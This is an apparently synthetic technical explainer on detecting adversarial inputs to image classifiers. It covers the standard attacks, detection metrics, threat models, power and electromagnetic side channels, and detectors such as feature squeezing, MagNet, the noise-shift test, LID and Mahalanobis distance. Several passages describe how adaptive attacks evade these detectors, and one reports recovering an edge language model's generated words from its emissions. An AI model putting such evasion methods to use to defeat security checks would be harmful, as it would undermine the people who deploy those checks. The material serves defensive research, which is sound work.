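# Detecting adversarial inputs from side channels and other auxiliary signals

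## Adversarial inputs, detectors and the attackers they face

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that takes in pixel values and returns a label. For example, it labels a photograph of a panda correctly but mislabels an altered copy that no person could tell from the original. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and found such images for every network they studied. The weakness persists after more than a decade of work on it, and the title of a 2026 theory paper gives its result: *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

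One response is to harden the model. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks on adversarial examples in place of natural images. Their best model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, classified only 46% of the images correctly under their strongest attacks. Detection is a more modest response that leaves the model as it is and adds a second mechanism to flag suspicious inputs, so that the system can refuse them or pass them to a person.

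Detectors differ mainly in what they read. An output-only detector reads only what the model returns (a label, scores or text) for one or more queries. Other detectors read an auxiliary signal, which is anything beyond those outputs, such as the values inside the network, the current the chip draws or earlier queries.

To put the definition formally, write $C(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to an input $x$, and suppose that this label is correct. An adversarial example is then an input $x+\delta$ with

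$$C(x+\delta)\neq C(x)\quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\varepsilon$ the attacker's budget. In a targeted attack the attacker also picks the wrong label in advance. The subscript $p$ fixes how one measures the size of the change, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three common choices. $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ. $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance, which stays small when many pixels each move a little, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel. None of them is a perfect measure of what looks similar to a person, as Carlini and Wagner concede, but nearly everyone uses them.

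Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small changes work using only a linear model. If a unit has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the unit's output by $\varepsilon mn$. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than $\varepsilon$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so if the weights average 0.1 in size, changing each number by 0.01 shifts the output by about 3.

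The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits from MNIST, another standard test set, until a person could hardly read them, and the network still classified 51% correctly. Perturbations designed to fool the network reduced its accuracy to zero with about a sixteenth of the random noise's standard deviation. A detector that only measured how noisy an image is would be measuring the wrong quantity.

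### The standard attacks

Most tests of detectors draw on the same few attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the model's loss $L$ (the measure of error that training minimises) with respect to the input, and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

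with $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $y$ for the true label. It is cheap and crude. With $\varepsilon=0.25$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, it drove a simple MNIST classifier to 99.9% error.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that step at a smaller size $\alpha$, and after each step projects the result back into the permitted region around the original image:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

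Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, which is why it became the default benchmark.

The attack of Carlini and Wagner, usually C&W, turns the problem round. FGSM and PGD look for the worst damage within a fixed budget; C&W looks for the smallest change that yields a chosen label $t$. In its $L_2$ form it minimises

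$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x+\delta)-Z_t(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, before the conversion to probabilities. The second term falls as the target class overtakes its nearest rival, and it stops falling once the lead reaches $\kappa$, so $\kappa$ sets how confident the wrong answer will be. A search picks the weight $c$.

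DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) also looks for the smallest change but accepts any wrong label. It treats the network as linear around the current image, uses a simple formula to find the nearest class boundary, steps to that boundary, and repeats until the label changes. Its perturbations averaged about a fifth the size of FGSM's, and about a tenth on ImageNet, which has much larger photographs.

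Success against FGSM alone is weak evidence that a detector works, because FGSM changes an image several times more than it needs to, and a larger change presumably gives the detector more to find. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* using examples generated with C&W, which they judged the stronger attack.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

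A detector computes a score $s(x)$ for each input and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold $\tau$. Many quantities can serve as the score, such as a second network's estimate that the input is adversarial, or the distance between the input's hidden activations and the usual ones. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026), a detector for small embedded chips, uses a probability from a statistical test on the chip's power draw and raises the alarm when that probability is low. AdvScan is also class-conditional, meaning that it compares an input's signal with what is normal for the class the model predicted, so the power draw for an input classified as "cat" should resemble the power draw for other cats.

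At a given threshold $\tau$, a detector's detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. Moving $\tau$ raises or lowers both rates together, so neither means much without the other. In Carlini and Wagner's 2017 tests, two detectors caught at least 98% of the C&W examples on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, for which the detectors' designers had made no claims, a detection rate of 70% came with a false positive rate of 40%.

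Authors often prefer to report a single number. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as $\tau$ varies, and the area under it (ROC-AUC) equals the probability that a random adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a random benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. However, the area counts every threshold, including those with false positive rates too high for practical use. F1 is computed at one threshold, as the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the precision (the share of alarms that are true). Unlike ROC-AUC, it depends on the proportion of adversarial inputs in the test set.

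That dependence is easy to underestimate. Suppose one input in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector has a detection rate of 94% and a false positive rate of 10%. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are adversarial, and the detector flags 94 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 99,900 benign inputs. Only 94 of the 10,084 alarms, or 0.93%, are true.

At one attack per 1,000 inputs, this detector's F1 is about 0.02. At the same threshold, it scores 0.92 on a test set with equal numbers of adversarial and benign inputs, as is usual in laboratory tests. For even half of its alarms to be true at the lower attack rate, its false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to a little under 0.1%. Real attack rates are mostly unknown and may well be lower than one in 1,000.

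### What the attacker knows and what the defender can reach

A threat model states the conditions under which a detector should work. Papers tend to reduce it to "white-box" or "black-box", which merges several independent questions into one.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. An attacker with white-box access knows its internals fully, while one with black-box access sees only its inputs and outputs. For cases in between, the survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) divides this knowledge into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters, any of which an attacker may know in part. An attacker without the parameters can still train a substitute model, attack that, and hope that the same inputs fool the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that they sometimes do. Between two small MNIST networks with layers of different widths, examples made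 for one fooled the other 6.6% of the time in one direction and 20.3% in the other. Those perturbations were close to the smallest that would fool the network they were made for.

The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) lists an attacker's knowledge of the detector separately from knowledge of the model. An attacker may have every weight of the model and not know that a detector is running beside it. Carlini and Wagner (2017) use three levels of knowledge about the detector. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows its type and training method but doesn't have the trained detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters.

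The terms static and adaptive come from the same distinction, and *RAID* (2020), which proposes a detector of its own, defines them. A static attack targets the model and ignores the detector, while an adaptive attack tries to fool both at once. Carlini and Wagner treat the static test as the minimum, since any detector worth having should catch an attacker who does not know it exists. A detector that fails this test will also fail harder ones, but a detector that passes may still fail them. When a paper reports a detection rate without describing the attacker, the rate usually comes from static attacks.

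How easily an attacker can measure the auxiliary signal depends on the signal and on the attacker's access. Anyone who has the model's weights can compute its hidden activations. Measuring power draw or emissions normally requires an instrument at the device, although *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a survey of leakage from deep learning chips, also describes remote routes, for example through caches that several customers of a cloud provider share. Paul and Zuzak assume an attacker who works only in software and never touches the device. That assumption is reasonable for a chip inside someone else's car, but less so if the same chip is on sale, because the attacker could buy one and study its signal.

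A cap on queries mainly hinders attackers who lack the model's weights and have to learn from its answers. An attacker with white-box access can search for an adversarial input privately and submit only the finished one, so a detector that looks for suspicious sequences of queries has no sequence to detect.

The last question is how much the defender can see of the model. The term "black-box" causes confusion here because it may describe either the defender's access or the attacker's. In AdvScan's scenario, a vendor ships a compiled model under a restrictive licence. The customer, who is the defender, owns the hardware and may clip a resistor into the power line, but cannot see weights or activations. The attacker may be the vendor or someone colluding with the vendor, with full white-box access. The defender therefore knows less about the model than the attacker does, which is the reason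 to read a physical signal. By contrast, a cloud provider running its own model can inspect any activation.

### Why a chip's power draw depends on its data

A side channel is a physical or microarchitectural by-product of computing that depends on the data a chip is processing. Transistors draw current when they switch. When a register changes value, the number of bits that flip depends on both the old value and the new one, so a chip can draw slightly different current for two inputs even when it runs exactly the same instructions on both. Paul and Zuzak explain that the wires supplying the chip cannot fully smooth out sudden demands for current, which causes small voltage drops that are visible from outside. The changing currents also give off electromagnetic fields, which a probe near the chip can pick up. A trace is the time series of such measurements recorded during one run of the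 model.

Mohammadi and colleagues include cache behaviour and running time among their side channels, and neither needs a probe. Cache behaviour reveals which memory blocks a program has accessed. Running time can depend on the input because some networks skip multiplications by zero to save computation.

Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, show how much information a trace can carry. They ran a small language model on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and held a magnetic probe under the circuit board. They recorded the step that multiplies the model's final hidden state, a list of 2,048 numbers, by a fixed table to score about 128,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). The model performs the same multiplication for every token, with only the hidden state's values changing. From the emissions alone, their classifier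 identified with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 medical and privacy-related words the model was generating.

The researchers worked in favourable conditions, with 2,415 traces for each word, a fixed processor speed, and a trigger signal to line up the recordings. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that scheduling and compiler optimisations add noise outside the laboratory.

The attacker holds the probe in that experiment. A defender can use one to detect attacks, and *EMShepherd* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2023) does this with electromagnetic traces. Instead of telling words apart, a detector has to separate an adversarial image from honest images that received the same label. Data-dependence makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the attack must leave unusual activity inside the network, and that activity must stand out from the ordinary variation between honest inputs.

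### Kinds of signal

| Signal | Examples | Who can read it | Does the single input determine it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | label, scores, text | anyone who can query the model | yes |
| Internal computation | hidden activations, gradients | whoever holds the weights | yes |
| Physical traces | power draw, emissions, cache misses | whoever can instrument the device or run software on it | yes, apart from noise and the state of the machine |
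| Information from elsewhere | earlier queries, a second sensor | whoever runs the whole system | no |

The last column does not follow the usual division between software and hardware. For a fixed model, the hidden activations are a function $h(x)$ of the input, so an attacker who chooses $x$ also chooses $h(x)$. A power trace is roughly $g(x)$ plus noise, and an attacker without the device may have trouble predicting it. But any information it contains about the input still comes from $x$, which the attacker chose.

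Some signals also depend on a quantity $z$ that the submitted input does not set, such as a record of earlier queries or the image from a second camera pointed at the same road. To control such a signal, the attacker must also control $z$, and may have no way to do so. Once the attacker knows the detector, whether the signal depends on $z$ matters more than whether it comes from a layer of the network or from a probe above the chip.

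## Detectors that use only the model's outputs

A model's outputs are the easiest signal to collect, so they are the baseline that detectors using a power probe or a second camera have to beat. A label alone reveals almost nothing, because the model returns "dog" both for an unaltered photo of a dog and for a photo of a cat altered to be classified as a dog. A list of probabilities for each class also shows which class came second and by how much. The defender can also run the model on slightly changed copies of an image and measure how much the output changes. If the model returns only labels, a cruder version of this test counts how often the label changes. Classifiers that read only a language model's replies are also output-only detectors.

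Most image classifiers turn their raw scores $Z_k$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{Z_k}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j}}.$$

Since $Z_j-Z_k=\log(p_j/p_k)$, a defender who sees the full probability vector can recover the gaps between raw scores, unless rounding has destroyed them.

Detectors that use changed copies of an image need the original image and must run the model again on the copies. They are still output-only if they compute their score entirely from what the model returns, but a defender who has only a log of past outputs could not use them.

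| Method | What the detector examines | Needs the image? | Extra model runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax score | one score vector | no | none |
| Feature squeezing | scores before and after simplifying the image | yes | one per simplification, usually two or three |
| MagNet's divergence test | scores for the image and for a reconstruction of it | yes | one |
| Noise-shift test | scores with and without added noise | yes | hundreds or more |

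### Thresholding the highest score

The simplest detector flags an input when the model's highest probability is low, using $s(x)=1-\max_k p_k(x)$ as the score. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested it on ordinary misclassifications and on inputs unlike the training data, but left adversarial examples to separate work. The method separated correct from incorrect classifications with a ROC-AUC of 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100.

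The probabilities are poor direct measures of confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise to an MNIST classifier, its highest probability averaged 91%. The detector nevertheless separated noise from digits with a ROC-AUC of 0.90, because real digits usually scored even higher. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the method as a general-purpose baseline that is not trivial to beat.

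An attacker, unlike random noise, can choose a confident wrong answer, for example by raising $\kappa$ in the C&W attack. With $K$ classes, a lead of $\kappa$ in raw score over every rival guarantees that

$$\max_k p_k \ge \frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-\kappa}}.$$

For ten classes, $\kappa=5$ gives the predicted class a probability of at least 94%, and $\kappa=10$ gives it at least 99.95%. At $\kappa=0$ the attack stops near the class boundary, where the top two classes almost tie and neither probability can be much above 50%. A confidence threshold catches these examples but misses the high-confidence ones, which need a somewhat larger perturbation. PGD tends to produce high-confidence examples anyway, because it keeps raising the loss after the label changes.

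Flagging unusually high confidence as well does not solve the problem, since the attacker can aim for an ordinary value. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues show this for a stricter detector in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), where they circumvented all thirteen published defences that they re-tested. Li and colleagues had built a classifier that rejects an input when its whole probability vector differs too much from the average vector for training images of the predicted class. An attack on the classifier alone escaped detection 80% of the time on MNIST and 90% on CIFAR-10. The researchers then altered each CIFAR-10 image until its features inside the network resembled those of an unmodified image from another class. This made the output vectors similar too, and the attack fooled the classifier and evaded the detector every time.

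### Feature squeezing

A single score vector gives the defender no way to tell what the model would have returned without the attacker's changes. Feature squeezing tries to approximate that missing comparison. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, started from the idea that images contain much more detail than a classifier needs, which leaves an attacker room to work in. They simplify the image, run the model on both versions and add up the differences between the two probability vectors:

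$$s(x)=\sum_k \big|p_k(x)-p_k(x_{\text{squeezed}})\big|.$$

One of their squeezers reduces the number of colour levels, so that an MNIST digit becomes pure black and white. Another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and a third smooths the image by averaging similar patches. When they combine squeezers, they use the largest distance as the score.

Suppose an attacker alters a photo of a cat so that a model with the classes cat, dog and ship labels it a dog. The model returns (0.08, 0.90, 0.02) for the altered image and (0.71, 0.24, 0.05) after median smoothing, so the distance between the outputs is 0.63 + 0.66 + 0.03 = 1.32. If reducing the colour levels instead gives (0.20, 0.76, 0.04), the distance from the original output is only 0.28. The combined score is the larger of the two distances, 1.32. For an unaltered photo of a dog, the output might move from (0.05,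 0.93, 0.02) to (0.09, 0.88, 0.03), a distance of 0.10.

The distance runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the probability that moves between classes. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, aiming for a false positive rate of at most 5%. On MNIST the threshold was 0.0029, so the detector flags an image when only 0.15% of the probability moves. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.14, or 57% of the probability, which usually means the predicted label changes. The CIFAR-10 threshold is higher because squeezing disrupts predictions more on colour photographs. Median smoothing alone cut the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on clean images from 94.8% to 89.3%.

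Against eleven static attacks, the best combinations detected 98.2% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet, with false positive rates of 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3%. A detector that catches a sophisticated attack can still miss a simple one. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught every example from C&W's $L_2$ attack but only 21% of those from FGSM, the crudest attack in the set. Xu and colleagues suspect that squeezing doesn't remove FGSM's larger perturbations.

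An adaptive attacker has to fool the model while keeping the distance below the threshold. Warren He and colleagues added the distance to the C&W attack's objective and reported 100% success against an earlier configuration of the detector. Xu and colleagues reran the attack on MNIST with their much lower threshold. It succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted as success, and on 44% and 24% for two ways of choosing a target label.

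Those attacks could change the images by any amount, and many of the resulting digits were visibly tampered with. When Xu and colleagues clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel, a common limit for MNIST, success fell to 1% or less. That is a fair objection to the 68%, but their description suggests that they clipped finished perturbations, which is a weaker test than searching within the limit from the start. They also ran no adaptive test on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, where the thresholds are far looser. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reported that stronger settings of existing attacks easily bypass the combined detector with little visible distortion.

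Xu and colleagues also tried making the squeezer unpredictable by randomly varying the cutoff between black and white. This reduced the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%, but an attacker who prepared for three cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5%, using even larger perturbations.

### MagNet's comparison with a reconstruction

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) replaces the fixed filters with autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input, trained only on normal images. A normal image should come through almost unchanged, while an adversarial one should move back towards the normal images.

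One of MagNet's detectors measures the distance between the image and its reconstruction. It never consults the classifier, so it is not an output-only detector, and it is the only kind that MagNet used on MNIST. For CIFAR-10 Meng added a test on the outputs. If $P$ is the classifier's probability vector for the image and $Q$ the vector for the reconstruction, the score is their Jensen-Shannon divergence:

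$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_k P_k\log\frac{P_k}{M_k}+\tfrac12\sum_k Q_k\log\frac{Q_k}{M_k},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

It is zero when the two vectors agree and grows as they separate.

When predictions are very confident, the divergence can be almost zero even if the raw scores change a lot. Suppose the raw scores are (20, 0, 0) for an image and (12, 0, 0) for its reconstruction. Softmax gives the winning class more than 99.99% both times, so the divergence is tiny. Meng therefore divides the raw scores by a "temperature" before applying softmax. At a temperature of 10, the two probabilities become 79% and 62%, and the divergence is much larger. MagNet runs the test at temperatures of 10 and 40.

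Images that pass MagNet's detectors go through an autoencoder once more, and the classifier labels the reconstruction. Meng counted MagNet as successful if it either rejected an adversarial image or classified it correctly. By that measure, MagNet scored above 99% against nine of ten static attacks on MNIST and above 75% against all ten on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues measured the detectors alone, which caught 95.6% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST at a false positive rate of 0.40%, but only 50.5% on CIFAR-10 at 1.28%. At the same false positive rates, feature squeezing caught 78.8% on MNIST and 61.9% on CIFAR-10.

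Meng acknowledged that MagNet fails against an attacker who knows its parameters, and proposed training several autoencoders and picking one at random for each use. In a CIFAR-10 test with eight autoencoders and the detectors removed, the classifier labeled about 81% of the adversarial images correctly. Most of that accuracy comes from the random choice. An attack prepared for one autoencoder nearly always worked against that one but failed more than 90% of the time against each of the others, and the defender picks one of the others seven times in eight.

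The attacker in that test prepared for a single autoencoder, but an attacker can prepare for many. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 of their own and made adversarial examples that worked against all of them. On a MagNet whose parameters they had not used, these examples succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average $L_2$ perturbation was 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for attacks on an undefended model. Keeping the parameters secret therefore did little more than force the attacker to use somewhat larger perturbations.

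MagNet is also less effective against some static attacks, in which the attacker does not know that MagNet is in use. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports this for examples made to keep the sum of all pixel changes small.

### The noise-shift test

Feature squeezing and MagNet try to remove the perturbation. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, used random noise only to probe the image, and looked at the direction in which the scores moved. Let $y$ be the class that the model predicts and $k$ any rival. The test computes how much the rival gains on the winner, on average, when noise $\eta$ is added:

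$$g_k(x)=\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[Z_k(x+\eta)-Z_y(x+\eta)\big]-\big[Z_k(x)-Z_y(x)\big].$$

The test then subtracts the average gain for clean images of class $y$ and divides by the standard deviation of those gains, which makes the detector class-conditional. It flags the image if the normalized gain for any rival class exceeds its threshold.

Suppose an altered image of a cat has raw scores of 4 for cat and 7 for dog, and copies of it with added noise average 5.5 for cat and 6 for dog. The noise shrinks cat's deficit from 3 to 0.5, a gain of 2.5. If cat gains 0.4 on average when noise is added to unaltered images of dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised gain is 4.2, which is very unusual and also points to cat as the correct label.

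Roth and colleagues argue that attacks find perturbations finely tuned to one image, so noise partly undoes them. The adversarial image is also very close to its original. On CIFAR-10, the distance between them was about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image. Noise should therefore move the scores back toward the original class. In Roth and colleagues' experiments, noise raised that class's probability but did not generally make it the highest, so a detector that counted label changes would have missed much of the effect.

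Against PGD, the test detected 99.1% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 with a false positive rate of 0.2% for a wide residual network, the strongest of three models. On ImageNet, it detected at least 99.6% for all five models, with false positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. The test achieved these results on static attacks using only the model's outputs, so a detector that reads an auxiliary signal and catches 99% of static attacks is weak evidence that the signal helps.

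Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the noise and optimised the perturbation to work on average over 100 noisy copies. Detection on the same CIFAR-10 network fell to 71.4%, at a false positive rate of 4.5%. They concluded that even an informed attacker could not evade the test.

Tramèr and colleagues found the gap in that evaluation by regrouping the formula:

$$g_k(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[Z_k(x+\eta)-Z_y(x+\eta)\big]}_{\text{fragility under noise}}+\underbrace{\big[Z_y(x)-Z_k(x)\big]}_{\text{lead without noise}}.$$

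C&W examples lie close to a class boundary, so noise easily changes their label and the fragility term is large. PGD examples have an abnormally large lead. To evade the test, an attacker has to keep both terms in their normal range. Optimising over noisy copies reduces the fragility but leaves the lead too large, so the test still catches most of the examples.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the test by changing each image, by at most 8/255 per pixel, so that its raw scores matched those of a clean image from another class. Detection dropped to 17%. When they also matched the scores on noisy copies, detection dropped to zero and the classifier was wrong every time. A version of the test with ten kinds of noise, which needs thousands of noisy copies of each image, did no better.

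In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) had independently built a very similar attack. They averaged the model's raw scores for ordinary images in each class, with and without noise, and made adversarial examples whose scores imitated those averages. At a 5% false positive rate, the test detected at most 2.2% of these examples, so it flagged them less often than ordinary images.

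Hosseini and colleagues then tried to repair the detector. A small neural network trained on the imitating examples caught 62.7% of such examples, but detection fell to 1.7% when the attacker included the new detector in the objective. Repeating the cycle of attack and retraining 25 times raised detection of the original imitation attack to 83.1%, but the final detector caught only 2.9% of examples from a new adaptive attack against it. They concluded that raw scores cannot reliably separate adversarial from honest images. Their experiments covered only one network on CIFAR-10, which is narrow support for such a general claim, though the retraining result is hard to dismiss.

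The conclusion may not hold for adversarially trained networks. Tramèr and colleagues point out that it is difficult to make one image's raw scores match those of another class in such a network, so their attack would probably fail. They left open how well the noise-shift test would work on these networks and whether a better attack exists.

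## Detectors that read hidden activations and gradients

A CIFAR-10 classifier returns only ten raw scores, so an attacker who wants to imitate an ordinary output has ten numbers to match. Its earlier layers hold hundreds or thousands of values, so an attacker should have to match many more numbers to evade a detector that reads them.

*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces* (Katzir and Elovici, 2018) gives another reason those values may look odd. Suppose a photo of a cat is altered so that the model labels it "dog". The photo must still resemble a cat, so the early layers should place it near other cats, but the final layers must place it near dogs to produce that label. An unaltered photo of a dog does not move from cats to dogs in this way. The final label doesn't reveal the move, but the layers in between might.

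To read activations, the defender needs to run the model in software that exposes each layer's values. Gradient methods also need a backward pass, the computation used in training to find how each weight affects the loss. A customer who has only a compiled model can do neither. The defender also needs normal images to learn what is usual, and most of these detectors need adversarial examples to train on as well.

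| Detector | What it measures | What the defender stores | Trained on adversarial examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | closeness to training images of the predicted class | last-layer activations of the training images | only when combined with other scores |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | how the neighbours spread out around the input, at every layer | about 100 normal images | yes |
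| Mahalanobis distance | distance to the nearest class, at several layers | class averages and a covariance matrix for each layer | yes, to weight the layers |
| Invariant checking (NIC) | whether each layer's values, and the step from one layer to the next, are usual | small classifiers for every layer | no |
| Gradient norm (GraN) | size of the loss gradient at every layer | one weight per layer and a constant | yes |

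### Kernel density and dropout uncertainty

Natural images fill a thin region of the space of all possible images. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assumed that attacks push an image out of this region. They looked for this shift in the last hidden layer, where the classes should be easier to tell apart than in raw pixels.

Their detector runs the model on $x$, notes the predicted class $t$ and the last hidden layer's activations $\phi(x)$, and compares these with the activations of every training image in that class:

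$$\hat K(x)=\sum_{x_i\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

A training image at distance $\sigma$ adds 0.37 to the sum, one at $2\sigma$ adds 0.018, and one at $3\sigma$ adds about 0.0001, so only close neighbours contribute much. A low total means the input lies far from the class the model assigned to it. The bandwidth $\sigma$ needs tuning because a value that is too small leaves gaps in the estimate between training images, and one that is too large makes everything look equally dense.

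Feinman and colleagues expected this score to miss adversarial examples that end up very close to the wrong class. They therefore added a second score based on dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons. Their detector keeps dropout on after training, runs the model $T=50$ times on the same image, and measures how much the output vectors $\hat y_i$ vary:

$$U(x)=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\|\hat y_i\|^2-\Big\|\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat y_i\Big\|^2.$$

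$U$ is zero if every run returns the same vector, and 0.5 if half the runs give all the probability to "cat" and the other half give it all to "dog". The score uses only outputs, but the defender has to alter the network to produce them, which requires access to its internals.

The two scores fail on different examples. Feinman and colleagues tested two versions of the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD. One stops once the label changes, and the other continues well past that point. On CIFAR-10, only 4% of the examples from the longer version had higher dropout uncertainty than the original images, because the attack had pushed them so far into the wrong class that dropping random neurons hardly affected the prediction. However, 98.8% of them had lower density than the originals.

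A logistic regression on both scores reached a ROC-AUC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, against static attacks. The benign inputs included images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations, which made the test harder than separating adversarial images from clean ones. The detector's lowest ROC-AUC was 0.72, against FGSM on CIFAR-10.

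### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Density depends on how many points lie near an input. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) looked at how quickly that number grows with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle takes in four times as many points, and in a solid, doubling the radius of a ball takes in eight times as many. The growth rate therefore reveals the dimension of the data around the input, even when the points have thousands of coordinates.

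They estimate the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) from the distances $r_1\le\dots\le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest normal images:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimated dimension is 1.7. With neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is 12.5, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so most neighbours are found at close to the maximum distance. Ma and Li's team also constructed a normal point and an adversarial point with the same number of neighbours, the same average distance to them and the same kernel density. The estimated dimension was 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial point.

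Natural images of one class lie near a surface of fairly low dimension. An attack can change every pixel, so it moves the image off that surface in directions in which natural images do not vary. The altered image's neighbours then tend to come from more than one class and together span more dimensions than any one class does, which is why adversarial examples should have the higher value.

The detector draws 100 normal training images at random, computes the LID of the input among them at every layer (26 in the CIFAR-10 network), and passes the values to a logistic regression trained on normal, noisy and adversarial images. Against static C&W attacks, it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on MNIST, 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on SVHN, compared with 0.95, 0.94 and 0.91 for a detector combining density and dropout uncertainty. When trained only on single-step FGSM-type examples, it still reached 0.93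 against C&W on CIFAR-10.

### The Mahalanobis distance

A layer's values do not vary independently. Some vary widely and others hardly at all, and many rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of both facts, and Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector on it. They compute the average feature vector $\hat\mu_c$ of the training images in each class $c$, and one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ that all classes share. The confidence score of an input with features $f(x)$ is

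$$M(x)=\max_c\;-\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big),$$

which is minus the squared distance to the nearest class. The nearest class need not be the one that the model predicted, so the detector is not class-conditional in the sense used for AdvScan.

Suppose a layer has only two features. The cats in the training set average $(0,0)$ and the dogs $(6,6)$, with

$$\hat\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat\Sigma^{-1}=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

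The positive entries off the diagonal mean that the two features usually rise and fall together. Now take one input at $(8,8)$ and another at $(8,4)$. Both are 2.83 away from the average dog in ordinary distance. Their differences from that average are $(2,2)$ and $(2,-2)$, so the squared Mahalanobis distances are

$$\frac{2\cdot4-2\cdot4+2\cdot4}{3}\approx2.67\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2\cdot4+2\cdot4+2\cdot4}{3}=8.$$

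The average cat is much further away in both cases (42.7 and 32), so the scores are −2.67 and −8. If clean dog inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, about 26% of them lie further from the average dog than the first input does, but only 1.8% lie further than the second. A threshold of −6 gives a false positive rate of 5% and flags only the second input, whose features are unusual in combination although neither is extreme alone.

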